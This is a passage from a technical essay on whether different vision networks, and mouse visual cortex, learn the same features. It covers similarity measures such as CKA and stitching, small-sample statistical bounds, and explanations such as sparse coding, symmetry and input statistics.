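Another approach gives up on pairing neurons and compares two layers as wholes. A popular measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each image and one column for each neuron in the first layer, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the second layer. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

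where $\lVert M \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in $M$. The numerator adds up the squared covariance, apart from a constant factor, of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. The denominator scales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when a layer is compared with itself.

CKA measures the similarity in geometry between two layers' activations. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the score, so the two networks that mix curves and fur differently get a perfect score of 1.

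A single feature can disappear from a layer while barely changing its CKA score. If two layers of 480 uncorrelated, equally active neurons are identical except that unrelated neurons have replaced all ten curve detectors in one of them, their CKA with enough images is 470/480, or about 0.98. Someone who took that score to mean the layers were nearly identical would miss that one of them has no curve detectors. Neurons with large activations also dominate the score. In the same simple setting, a neuron whose activations vary ten times as widely counts 10,000 times as much, because the formula squares the variances.

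Chance can also raise the score. If two layers each have $p$ neurons with completely random activations, their expected score on $n$ images is roughly $p/(n+p)$. For 480 neurons, that is about 0.5 with 480 images and about 0.05 with 10,000. Corrected versions of the formula remove this bias, but not the similarity that comes from using the same images. Two untrained networks can score well above zero because photographs with similar pixels tend to stay similar after passing through random filters. Scores for trained networks are more informative when researchers report them next to scores for untrained networks of the same design.

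### Joining one network to another

To test whether one network can use what another has computed, researchers can also run an image through the first few layers of network A and pass the result to the later layers of network B. A direct swap usually fails, but it can fail even when the networks are identical except for the order of their neurons. So researchers usually insert a small connecting layer, called a stitch, and train only that layer. If the combined network classifies images well, they conclude that A's activations contain what B's later layers need.

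Unlike correlation and CKA, stitching tests whether the information is usable, but it can also succeed when the features are entirely different. Consider the two tiny networks described earlier, which detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A counts how many inputs are on, while B has one neuron for each input being on alone. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are A's hidden neurons, stitching succeeds by passing $h_1 - 2h_2$ to B's first hidden neuron and 0 to its second.

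| Input | Hidden neurons of A | What the stitch passes to B | B's own hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| only $p$ on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| only $q$ on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| both on | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The stitched network is always right, but no neuron in A has a counterpart in B. If the four inputs are equally common, the CKA between the two hidden layers is only about 0.04, which means they are almost unrelated by that measure. The stitching and CKA results are both correct, because stitching tests whether B's last layer can produce the right outputs from A's activations, while CKA measures how similarly the two layers arrange the inputs.

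In this example, the stitch did some of the computation. A more powerful stitch could do more, so researchers need to keep it simple, for example by allowing only a linear map. They also need to try stitching in the early layers of an untrained network as a control. This is especially important in early vision, where random filters may preserve most of the image and B still has many layers left to process it. Stitching at an early layer could therefore succeed even if the first network contained no curve detectors.

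### Evidence that would establish sameness

To decide whether AlexNet and InceptionV1 share a curve detector, researchers could reasonably start with controlled images instead of more photographs. Olah's group tested InceptionV1 with drawn curves and with drawings of sharp angles that they gradually rounded. The curve neurons responded more strongly as the angles became rounder. Researchers could show the same drawings to a candidate neuron in AlexNet, allowing for differences in image scale, and compare the full pattern of responses. The comparison should include weak and moderate responses, because the made-up neurons $a$ and $b$ differ in those.

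The drawings also have to separate the feature from whatever usually accompanies it. For the fur and dog detectors, they would need to show fur without dogs and dogs without fur. If two neurons still agree when the likely alternatives vary independently, it is much harder to argue that they are merely correlated. But no set of images can rule out every alternative, which is one reason to look inside the networks as well.

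Comparing weights across networks is hard because a weight means little until we know what the neuron at the other end does. If a neuron in AlexNet draws on the seventh filter in a layer, we can't look for the same connection in InceptionV1 until we have found that filter's counterpart. First-layer weights are the exception because they apply directly to pixels, so researchers can compare Gabor filters in different networks without matching anything else first. They could then use the matched edge detectors to compare the weights of line detectors, and the matched line detectors to compare the weights of curve detectors. This is essentially the standard that Olah and colleagues set in 2020. Early vision is the best place to try it because there are few layers to work through.

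If the responses matched but the weights differed, the two networks would share a feature but not a circuit, and a researcher could not use an account of how one network builds the feature to explain how the other does.

Removing the neurons would test whether the networks also use the feature in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos use curves in their example of a strong hypothesis. If networks need curve-selective neurons, removing those neurons should reduce accuracy on images with round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If a network instead relies on curve directions spread over several neurons, removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons. To compare two networks, one could check whether accuracy drops on the same classes in both, and whether it drops more than it does after removing randomly chosen neurons that are equally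 active.

This kind of test can catch differences that stitching misses. In the tiny network A, removing the second hidden neuron causes an error only when both inputs are on. In B, removing either neuron causes an error only when a single input is on, so neither removal reproduces the effect in A.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment in which removing a language model's neuron for tracking whether a text is positive or negative barely changed how well the model could detect sentiment. Neighbouring curve detectors overlap in the orientations they respond to, so removing one of ten might have just as little effect even if the network depends heavily on the family. To test for that dependence, researchers would have to remove the whole family in each network, along with any curve directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in combinations of other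 neurons.

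## How much a handful of similar models can show

If every test of sameness showed that the four networks pictured in the 2020 essay have the same curve detectors, the result would cover only those four networks, but the universality hypothesis is about all the others too.

### Four out of four

If a share $q$ of all networks lack curve detectors, and someone draws $n$ networks at random, the chance that every one of them has curve detectors is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

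$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If four networks are drawn independently at random and all have curve detectors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of networks without them is $1 - 0.05^{1/4}$, or about 53%. The result is therefore compatible with half of all networks having no curve detectors.

| Networks drawn, all with the feature | Share of networks that could still lack it |
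|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For curve detectors, the row for three networks is arguably the right one, because the team studied these detectors in InceptionV1 before looking for them elsewhere, so InceptionV1 could not have failed the test. For high-low frequency detectors, one can add InceptionV3, InceptionV4 and the AlexNet trained on Places365, which makes six networks besides InceptionV1 and gives a bound of 39%.

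Even these figures are generous, because the networks are not a random sample. They are well-known designs that were easy to obtain. All are convolutional, most learned to label the same collection of photographs, and their training methods were similar. Three are versions of Inception. A feature that recurs across them may result from these similarities, which makes it weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Similarly, an odd bone found in four species of finch is weak evidence about vertebrates, since the four species probably inherited it from one ancestor.

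In the extreme case, networks fall into families whose members either all have a feature or all lack it. Four networks from one family then count as a single draw, and the bound rises from 53% to 95%. More networks from that family would not lower it. If 400 convolutional ImageNet classifiers all had curve detectors, we could conclude that fewer than 1% of such classifiers lack them, but we would still have only one draw from the set of families. The real situation is probably less extreme, but nobody knows by how much. The most useful systems to examine next are therefore those that lack something the original networks shared.

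### 1.4 billion filters

For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 647 publicly available convolutional networks, built for 11 tasks and trained on 71 datasets. The datasets ranged from everyday photographs to medical scans and astronomical images. They extracted over 1.4 billion filters from these networks. A filter is the 3×3 grid of weights that links one neuron to one neuron in the layer below.

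They first divided each filter by its largest weight, so that only its shape mattered. Principal component analysis then gave them nine basic patterns, and they could write every filter as the average filter plus a weighted sum of these patterns. For any group of networks, they made a histogram of each of the nine coefficients. They measured the shift between two groups by

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat a_i \sum_x \big(P_i(x) - Q_i(x)\big)\,\log \frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

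where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the two groups' histograms for coefficient $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is the share of the variation among filters that pattern $i$ explains. $D$ is zero if all nine pairs of histograms are identical.

Most of the shifts were small. Networks of one architectural family trained for the same task had nearly the same distributions, mostly regardless of their training images. When the researchers retrained ResNet-9, a small residual network, from different seeds, $D$ stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones, the limit was 0.026, about fifty times higher. Networks that classify images, outline objects or locate objects also had similar distributions. But the outlining and locating networks typically contain a classification network as their main component, so counting their similarity as independent evidence would again treat related networks as unrelated.

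The clearest outliers were discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. Their filters looked almost as random as before training. Networks for medical images also stood out because many of their filters were close to zero. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most of the shifts to degenerate layers like these, not to real differences in structure. Such layers have more filters than they need or too little training. They conclude that a network can be pre-trained on almost any images if the collection is large and varied enough.

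Some of their results fit less well with the usual picture of early vision, in which early layers agree and only late ones diverge. Among classifiers, models differed most in the first and last layers. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022), an earlier analysis of 391 networks by the same researchers, found the largest shifts between individual architectures. It also reported that tasks made more of a difference, even with related architectures and the same data. From the larger collection, the researchers concluded that shifts are mostly independent of task. This conclusion deserves some caution because it changed when the sample grew, and the larger sample is still uneven. Of its 647 networks, 355 are ImageNet classifiers and only one was trained on plants.

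Similar distributions of weights are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because two networks can have identical histograms and no filters in common. Suppose each filter combines two basic patterns, brightness that rises from left to right and brightness that rises from bottom to top. Half of network A's filters have the coefficients $(1, 1)$ and half have $(-1, -1)$. Half of network B's have $(1, -1)$ and half have $(-1, 1)$. In both networks, each coefficient is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so $D = 0$. But A's filters respond to edges along one diagonal and B's to edges along the other.

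The comparison also ignores which neurons each filter connects. Shuffling all the 3×3 filters within a layer would almost certainly ruin the network but would not change $D$. Even two untrained networks would score close to zero if they had the same kind of random weights. Gavrikov and Keuper use the distributions to study how networks respond to different image data, and for that purpose the order of the filters may not matter. They do not claim to have matched features.

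The database also leaves out the best-studied circuit, because it contains only 3×3 filters and the weights connecting InceptionV1's curve detectors form 5×5 grids.

### Curve detectors without convolution

A vision transformer is a better test of whether convolution causes the recurring features. It combines information from different patches of the image through a mechanism called attention, rather than sliding small filters across the image in every layer. Its architecture therefore does less to make it treat a curve the same way in every position.

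*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of three vision transformers: an image classifier, CLIP (trained on captioned images) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. They found curve detectors in the classifier's second layer and measured how each one responded as a curve was rotated, much as Olah's group had done with InceptionV1. Each detector responded at a particular angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

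This is probably the best addition to the evidence on curve detectors since 2020, because it removes the most obvious thing the original four networks had in common. It also depended on comparing SAE features, since a search for single curve neurons might well have failed. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field judged SAE features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer.

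The researchers also traced the circuit behind a detector of upward-bulging curves in a slightly later layer. Colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, which helps to form a curve detector. The line and curve detectors then combine to form the detector of upward-bulging curves. The researchers describe this circuit as mechanistically similar to the one in InceptionV1.

The similarity is real, but more limited than the word "circuit" suggests. In InceptionV1, the key evidence was that the positive weights lie along an arc. The transformer analysis averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuit small enough to read but discards where each line or curve lies. It also uses gradients to estimate how strongly one feature influences another, and it leaves out the attention mechanism that moves information between patches. The analysis therefore gives good reason to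 think that lines feed curves in both networks, but it doesn't establish that both networks arrange the lines in the same way.

Some of the transformer's other features depend on its architecture. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when they fit inside a single patch. Others respond to particular rows, columns or positions in the image, whatever the image contains. An early convolutional neuron could hardly do this, except near the borders, because it applies the same weights everywhere. A catalogue of InceptionV1's features would help someone studying this transformer, but it would leave out features like these.

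The curve measurements come from one transformer, which was trained to classify photographs, as the older networks were. The researchers' detailed case studies cover curves and positions, and don't show whether transformers form high-low frequency detectors.

### What many networks share with each other

Larger studies have compared whole representations instead of named detectors. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity in several sets of networks. Each dimension is a principal component, a direction along which a layer's activations vary from image to image. For each dimension, Chen and Bonner tried to predict its value from a weighted sum of another network's activations, repeating this for every other network in the set. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on images not used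 for fitting, and defined the dimension's universality as the median of these correlations.

They then did the same with people's brains in place of the other networks. Eight people had looked at 872 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity through changes in blood flow, and the mean correlation over the eight people gave each dimension a brain similarity score. The rank correlations between universality and brain similarity were as follows:

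| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for a component's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of ResNet-18, different seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures, same task | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 copies of ResNet-50, different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all the trained sets, most dimensions had universality close to zero, even when the networks differed only in their random seed. A small minority were highly universal, and those were the ones human brain activity predicted best. The pattern was much the same in the set with 19 architectures, which included transformers as well as convolutional networks, so convolution does not seem to be the main reason for the agreement.

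The last row of the table shows why the control matters. Untrained networks also share dimensions, and the correlation between universality and brain similarity is highest in these networks. However, the most universal dimensions of trained networks match the brain far better than those of untrained networks.

These figures could support arguments for or against universality. Networks share little if each dimension counts equally, but many principal components account for very little of a layer's activity, and the universal ones tend to be large. Chen and Bonner also report that reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions has little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Small dimensions can easily have little effect on a score that weights large ones heavily, so this result does not show that brains and networks have only ten features in common.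 A layer could likewise lose all ten curve detectors and keep a CKA of 0.98. The researchers had also pooled each neuron's activity over the whole image, which removes information about position, and fMRI averages over a great many cells, so their results can't show whether people have curve cells.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* addresses the problem of related models more directly. It covers 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. The researchers measured how similarly each model represents 22,248 photographs of objects in the layer just before the output, and broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Leaving out entire families of models gave much the same ranking (a correlation of 0.83), so the agreement is not just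 an effect of counting near-copies.

However, the highest score was 0.54, whereas two runs of the analysis on the same model typically agree at about 0.84. People also looked at the images that score highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. They could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. More universal dimensions were also easier to interpret at three earlier depths.

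That is a problem for the argument from early vision, which began with features researchers could understand. The dimensions that don't recur also contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did, and a dimension's universality had almost no correlation (0.01) with its importance.

### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Brains are the available cases least closely related to artificial image networks, since they have different hardware and did not learn from ImageNet. Olah and colleagues mention in passing that curve detectors are believed to exist in biological networks too. If so, primates and image networks may well share them, but the essay reports no measurements comparing how the cells and the artificial neurons respond. Curves are also an obvious feature to look for, so this match was not a surprising prediction.

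According to the essay, if artificial networks predicted a feature that was unknown in biology and someone then found it in a brain, that "would be extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis." Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described cells that look rather like them. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, and trained a convolutional network to predict each cell's responses. They used it to generate 20 images per cell that were as different from one another as possible, each predicted to produce at least 85% of the cell's best response. When they showed these images to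 the same mice, the real responses across 500 cells averaged 75% of the response to the best image.

For many cells, the images shared a structure in which one part of the cell's field had to contain a particular pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop of a certain texture. Images built this way drove the cells at 86% of the level of the original set, compared with 31% for images that used one texture throughout. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. When the researchers filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes, 99% of the modelled cells responded most to an image with a boundary in it. For 39% of cells, the stripes on either side of that boundary differed only in fineness.

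The mouse cells match high-low frequency detectors well but not exactly. In InceptionV1, the smooth side of a detector takes input from neurons that respond to smooth texture in general, whereas the mouse cells respond to a specific pattern there. Ding and colleagues make the comparison in their discussion but did not test it. Nobody has shown the same images to the mouse cells and to the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1 and compared the responses.

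Another concern is that the researchers studied the cells through a convolutional network, which might have biased the images. In their checks, a model with a different architecture produced similar images, simulated textbook cells did not show the same preference for boundaries, and the two-part images had the expected effect in live mice. However, they tested the striped bird images only on the model.

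The study is also more convincing because the team had not set out to find high-low frequency detectors. They let the recordings determine what the cells respond to and noticed the resemblance afterwards. But the search was open-ended, and InceptionV1 has dozens of families of neurons that might have resembled something in a mouse. The 2020 essay had named this family in advance, so the match is not just a coincidence picked out after the fact. Still, it is only one success, and there is no list of other predictions to show how many failed.

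The strength of the evidence depends on what else could explain it. One hypothesis is that neural networks in general converge on the same features. Another is that systems which learn from natural scenes converge only on a few simple detectors, because the scenes contain the same regularities. Objects often differ from their backgrounds in fineness of texture, so both hypotheses lead us to expect cells that act as high-low frequency detectors. If each gave a 50% chance of finding such cells, finding them would not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. It is strong evidence, though, against a third hypothesis, that these detectors are an accident of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

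So the essay's phrase "extremely strong evidence" seems too strong for universality across models and tasks. The mouse cells are good evidence for the narrower claim that some early visual features recur in very different systems, perhaps better evidence than another hundred ImageNet classifiers would be. But the result may not carry over to primates. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) cites evidence that complex features emerge earlier in the visual pathway in mice than in primates, so a monkey might have similar cells in a later area, or none. Ding and colleagues name primates as an important next test.

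## Why early vision may be a special case

If mice and InceptionV1 share high-low frequency detectors because both process natural scenes, the finding may not extend to a network that has never processed an image.

A finding about one system carries over to another only if the same cause operates in both. Suppose a drug lowers a rat's blood pressure by blocking an enzyme. The result is a good guide to people if blocking the enzyme has the same effect in people. But to find that out, it seems, researchers would have to study people, and then they would no longer need the rats. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His solution is to compare the two systems only in part. Once researchers know how the drug works in rats, they need to check only the steps where rats and people are likely to differ.

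Judging whether a finding will generalize is in one respect easier with neural networks, because researchers often know a network's architecture, training data and objective before they examine its neurons. If they knew that curve detectors form because of convolution, for example, they could tell right away whether another network uses it. But several causes could explain why early detectors recur, and some of them would not apply in deeper layers or in text.

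### Regularities in photographs

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave an algorithm natural images and required only that it describe them sparsely, with few active parts at a time. As Fel and colleagues recount, the parts it learned were localized and oriented, like the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex. The algorithm had no labels and no objects to recognize. In a common version of this method, called sparse coding, one looks for patterns $\varphi_i$ and strengths $a_i$ that make the following small over many image patches $x$:

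$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i \varphi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

This is nearly the formula for a sparse autoencoder, applied to pixels instead of activations.

A small example shows how sparsity can settle which patterns the method finds. Suppose patches contain two kinds of part, an upright edge and a level edge. Each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and has strength 1 or −1 with equal chance. The method could use the two edges as its patterns, or it could use their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt 2$. Both choices reconstruct every patch perfectly, but their average penalties (leaving out $\lambda$) differ:

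$$\text{separate edges: } 2p, \qquad \text{mixtures: } \sqrt2\,p\,(2-p)$$

With $p = 0.1$, these are 0.20 and 0.27, so the method selects the separate edges, as it does whenever $p$ is below about 0.59. Correlations alone could not distinguish the edges from the mixtures, because both sets are uncorrelated and equally variable. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier theorems that give conditions under which sparse coding recovers the parts that generated the data.

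This argument is not specific to images. Text also has parts that are usually absent, so two networks trained on the same text might learn features for the same parts. At most, this gives some reason to expect recurring features of some kind in language models. Those features would represent parts of text, and the argument does not suggest that a language model contains an edge detector or anything that corresponds to one.

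It also weakens with depth. The data for a deeper layer are the activations of the layer below, so two networks that agree exactly in one layer receive the same data in the next. But small disagreements can accumulate. If each layer kept 90% of the agreement in the layer before it, about 43% would remain after eight steps.

### Symmetry and convolution

A good classifier should give the same answer if the cat in a photograph is moved a little to the left. Marchetti and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of invariance determines a network's first-layer weights.

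The simplest case is a ring of $d$ pixels and one neuron with complex weights $w_j$, whose output is $|\sum_j w_j x_j|^2$. Suppose the output never changes when the signal $x$ moves one step around the ring. Then for every complex signal $x$,

$$\Big|\sum_j w_{j+1}\, x_j\Big|^2 = \Big|\sum_j w_j\, x_j\Big|^2$$

This is possible only if the two lists of weights differ by a single factor $c$ of absolute value 1. So $w_{j+1} = c\,w_j$, and therefore $w_j = w_0\,c^{\,j}$. After $d$ steps the ring closes, which means that $c^d = 1$ (unless all the weights are zero) and

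$$w_j = w_0\, e^{2\pi i k j/d}$$

for some whole number $k$. The weights form a wave with $k$ cycles around the ring, whatever the training data were.

The full theorem covers any finite group of symmetries, including ones where the order of operations matters. For deep networks, it applies only to the first layer, and only if that layer has complex-valued weights and its neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. The later layers must also give each first-layer neuron a different weight, at least for weak inputs.

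Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Most networks have real weights, and it is unclear whether the theory covers attention. More importantly for early vision, the waves in the theorem extend over the whole input, whereas Gabor filters fade out after a few stripes. The theorem therefore does not cover Gabor filters, and the researchers suspect that extending it would require a different kind of algebra.

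The theorem is also hard to apply to convolutional networks. A convolutional network can apply any filter, even a random one, at every position around the ring and add up the results. Shifting the image changes only the order of the sum, so the total is invariant without any waves. The theorem excludes this case because the sum gives every position the same weight. Shift invariance therefore doesn't force convolutional networks to learn Gabor filters. Rotation invariance might still play a part, because ordinary convolution does not build it in.

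Convolution itself doesn't seem necessary either. Sparse coding produces oriented filters without it, and at least one vision transformer has curve detectors.

Exact symmetries are rare in text, since reordering the words in a sentence usually changes its meaning. Arithmetic on a clock face does have an exact symmetry, and Marchetti and colleagues cite networks trained on it as a case where full waves appear. So symmetry may explain some recurring features outside vision, but it gives little reason to expect such features in a network trained on ordinary prose.

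### Closeness to the input

When image networks are trained on the same photographs, their first layers all receive the same data. Each first-layer neuron also receives only a small patch of the image, which contains very little information about the correct label. If labels have little effect on the first layer, networks trained for different tasks could easily end up with similar filters.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, tested an extreme version of this idea. They gave each image a label at random, so there was nothing to learn about its content and a network could only memorize. They proved that the first layer still comes to reflect the images. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance of the inputs and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of the first-layer weights over many training runs. If the inputs follow a Gaussian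 distribution centred on zero, and the starting weights favour no direction, then

$$\Sigma_x v = \sigma^2 v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Sigma_w v = \tau^2 v$$

The main directions of variation in the data are also main directions of variation in the weights. The proof uses only symmetry, so the result holds for any learning rate, number of labels or design of the later layers. Training can affect only the sizes $\tau$. In the experiments, $\tau$ typically rose with $\sigma$ and then fell.

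Photographs are not Gaussian, so the researchers also checked this on CIFAR10. The alignment held approximately there, with random labels and with real ones.

This is good evidence that data can shape the first layer without a meaningful task, but it isn't about Gabor filters. The result describes an average over many runs, and Maennel and colleagues note that one cannot see the alignment in individual filters. In the example of the two edges, the data vary equally in all directions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect separate edges rather than mixtures.

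They also tested whether the data could shape deeper layers. They built starting filters for one layer from the statistics of its inputs, computed the layer's outputs, and treated these as the data for the next layer. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a small convolutional network with ordinary starting filters had a test accuracy of 31%. Accuracy rose to 33% when the first layer was built from the data, 37% when the first two were, and 40% when all three were. After 1,000 steps, the gain from building all three was only about 3 percentage points (from 53% to 56%). The input statistics are therefore useful for setting the starting filters of more than one layer, but a network with three convolutional layers is too shallow to show how many layers this works for.

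Later layers behaved differently in networks trained on random labels. Their neurons specialized, and in some settings many almost stopped activating when the researchers switched the networks to a new task. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) compared networks trained on true and random labels and concluded that there is "One way to Learn" but "N ways to Memorize". If they are right, agreement between whole networks depends partly on whether the labels contain something to learn.

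Being close to the input means something different in a language model, which starts by looking up a learned list of numbers for each word or word fragment. These are arbitrary symbols, and before training nothing relates them to each other in the way that brightness relates neighbouring pixels. Two language models with different vocabularies also don't receive the same inputs.

### Usefulness for other tasks

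Edges may also recur because almost any visual task needs them. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how far into a network this usefulness extends. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify the B images. As a control, they did the same with the first $n$ layers of the B network.

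The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The third did slightly worse, and accuracy fell more clearly from the fourth layer on. But accuracy also fell in the control networks when the researchers froze layers three to six, even though those layers had been trained on the same task. The original neurons had adapted to one another during training, and training new upper layers could not restore that co-adaptation. This accounted for most of the loss in layers three to five. Features that were too specific to their original task were the main problem only in layers six and seven.

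The team then made the halves as different as possible, with man-made objects in one and natural things in the other. By the last transferred layer, accuracy dropped by 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Transferred layers still worked better than random ones. With three or more random layers, the network did little better than guessing.

These results fit the idea that early features are useful for many tasks and later ones for fewer. However, the experiments measure whether a second network can use the features, which it might never have learned on its own. All the tasks were image classification, so "general" here means general across collections of photographs.

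Yosinski and colleagues also remark that Gabor filters are so common in the first layer that researchers who find anything else suspect bad settings or a software bug. This may make networks look slightly more alike than they are, because a researcher who gets odd filters will probably change the settings and try again, and the odd network will never appear in a paper. Gabor filters would surely still be very common without this effect, but it is another reason not to treat published networks as a random sample.

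Some features could be widely useful for text as well. Knowing which language a text is in probably helps a language model predict whatever comes next. A feature that detects the language might be as widely useful as an edge detector, but showing this would require evidence from language models.

### Differences between seeds

Networks can diverge because they are trained on different tasks, but they can also diverge when only their starting weights differ. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of each of two convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and ten copies of AlexNet on ImageNet. For each layer, they measured the distance between the activations for every pair of images in a set of 1,000. They defined the consistency between two networks as the squared correlation between their lists of distances.

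Consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in one of the CIFAR10 designs and 71% in the other, even though networks of the same design were almost equally accurate. Training the networks on entirely separate images from the same categories produced a fall of about the same size.

AlexNet's consistency fell to its lowest value, 62%, in the first of the fully connected layers near the end, then rose to 84% in the layer just before the output. Li and colleagues had also found their lowest agreement in a middle layer of AlexNet. One explanation is that the photographs constrain one end of the network and the labels constrain the other, leaving the layers in between the most freedom to vary. But this can't fully explain the results, because the design that fell to 44% did so in its last convolutional layer.

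The size of the fall also depends on what one compares:

| Comparison in the last layer of the 44% design | Consistency |
|---|---|
| individual images, by the correlation between their activations | 44% |
| individual images, by ordinary straight-line distance | 74% |
| category averages, by the correlation between their activations | 88% |

The networks had largely similar representations of how whole categories relate to one another, for example whether cats are closer to dogs than to trucks. They differed mostly in how they related individual images, such as which two cats are most alike, because training to separate categories does not determine those details. Dropout, a technique that turns off random neurons during training, raised the 44% to about 65%, so the size of these differences also depends on the training method.

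Mehrer and colleagues found that consistency between networks was highest after the first round of training and then declined. This counts against the idea that training moves networks toward one best solution, although the early agreement may only reflect which photographs have similar pixels.

None of these figures is a count of features, though. Networks with the same features can differ in geometry, and Longon and colleagues' comparison of SAE features across seeds suggests that part of the decline may come from superposition.

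More recently, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that vision networks from the same family are much more alike than networks from different families. Although they were trained on the same dataset, the networks "do not seem to converge to a single solution".

### Recurring units beyond the early layers

Some units for complex things do recur. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) looked for matching units in eight vision models. Three of the models generate images. The other five analyse images and include residual networks and transformers trained with labels, captions or neither. The researchers correlated the units' activations at every position in 1,600 generated images at a time. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. For a match across several models, the same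 unit in a generator also needed a partner in every model that analyses images.

They typically found around 50 shared concepts. For ImageNet's tench class (a fish), these included the fish, a person's head, a hand, a shirt, outlines and shading. These concepts are very different from edge detectors, and neither convolution nor a shared training objective explains them.

But fifty concepts is a small number for models with many thousands of units. A match can also be spurious. In two models, a supposed tongue unit fired where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue was not visible. The matched units may respond to the place where a tongue usually appears rather than to the tongue itself.

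Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, repeated the search in much larger models. In vision, they compared image generators with models that analyse images, with about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so chance does not explain the result. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction is about a third as large.

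The researchers explain this as competition for clean neurons. Suppose the $r$-th most important feature is worth $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly a single neuron represents it. A network with $N$ neurons then chooses the $s_r$ to

$$\text{maximize } \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

At the best allocation, a bit more cleanness must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. That makes $w_r/(1+s_r)$ constant and gives

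$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0$$

with $s_r = 0$ for all less important features. Spending the whole budget puts the cutoff $r_0$ in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$ for large networks. The number of features with a clean neuron therefore grows more slowly than the network, and a power of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.7$.

If this model is right, features recur as clean neurons because they are important, whether or not they are close to the input. The same cause would then exist in deep layers and in networks trained on text, and many unmatched neurons would contain shared features in different mixtures. But the model assumes that networks trained on the same data have the same features in the same order of importance. It explains why only some of these features would appear as matching neurons, and the matches can't confirm that the rest are shared.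 The main counts also pool all layers, so they don't show how recurrence changes with depth.

In a separate line of work, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues proposed the "master key filters hypothesis" in several papers from 2024 and 2025. The hypothesis is summed up in the title of one of them, *Deep filters are general*. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) relates eight such filters to idealized receptive fields from scale-space theory, a mathematical treatment of images at different levels of blur.

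The hypothesis is about depthwise-separable networks, which split convolution into two steps:

$$y_c(p) = \sum_d k_c(d)\,x_c(p+d), \qquad z_j(p) = \sum_c m_{jc}\,y_c(p)$$

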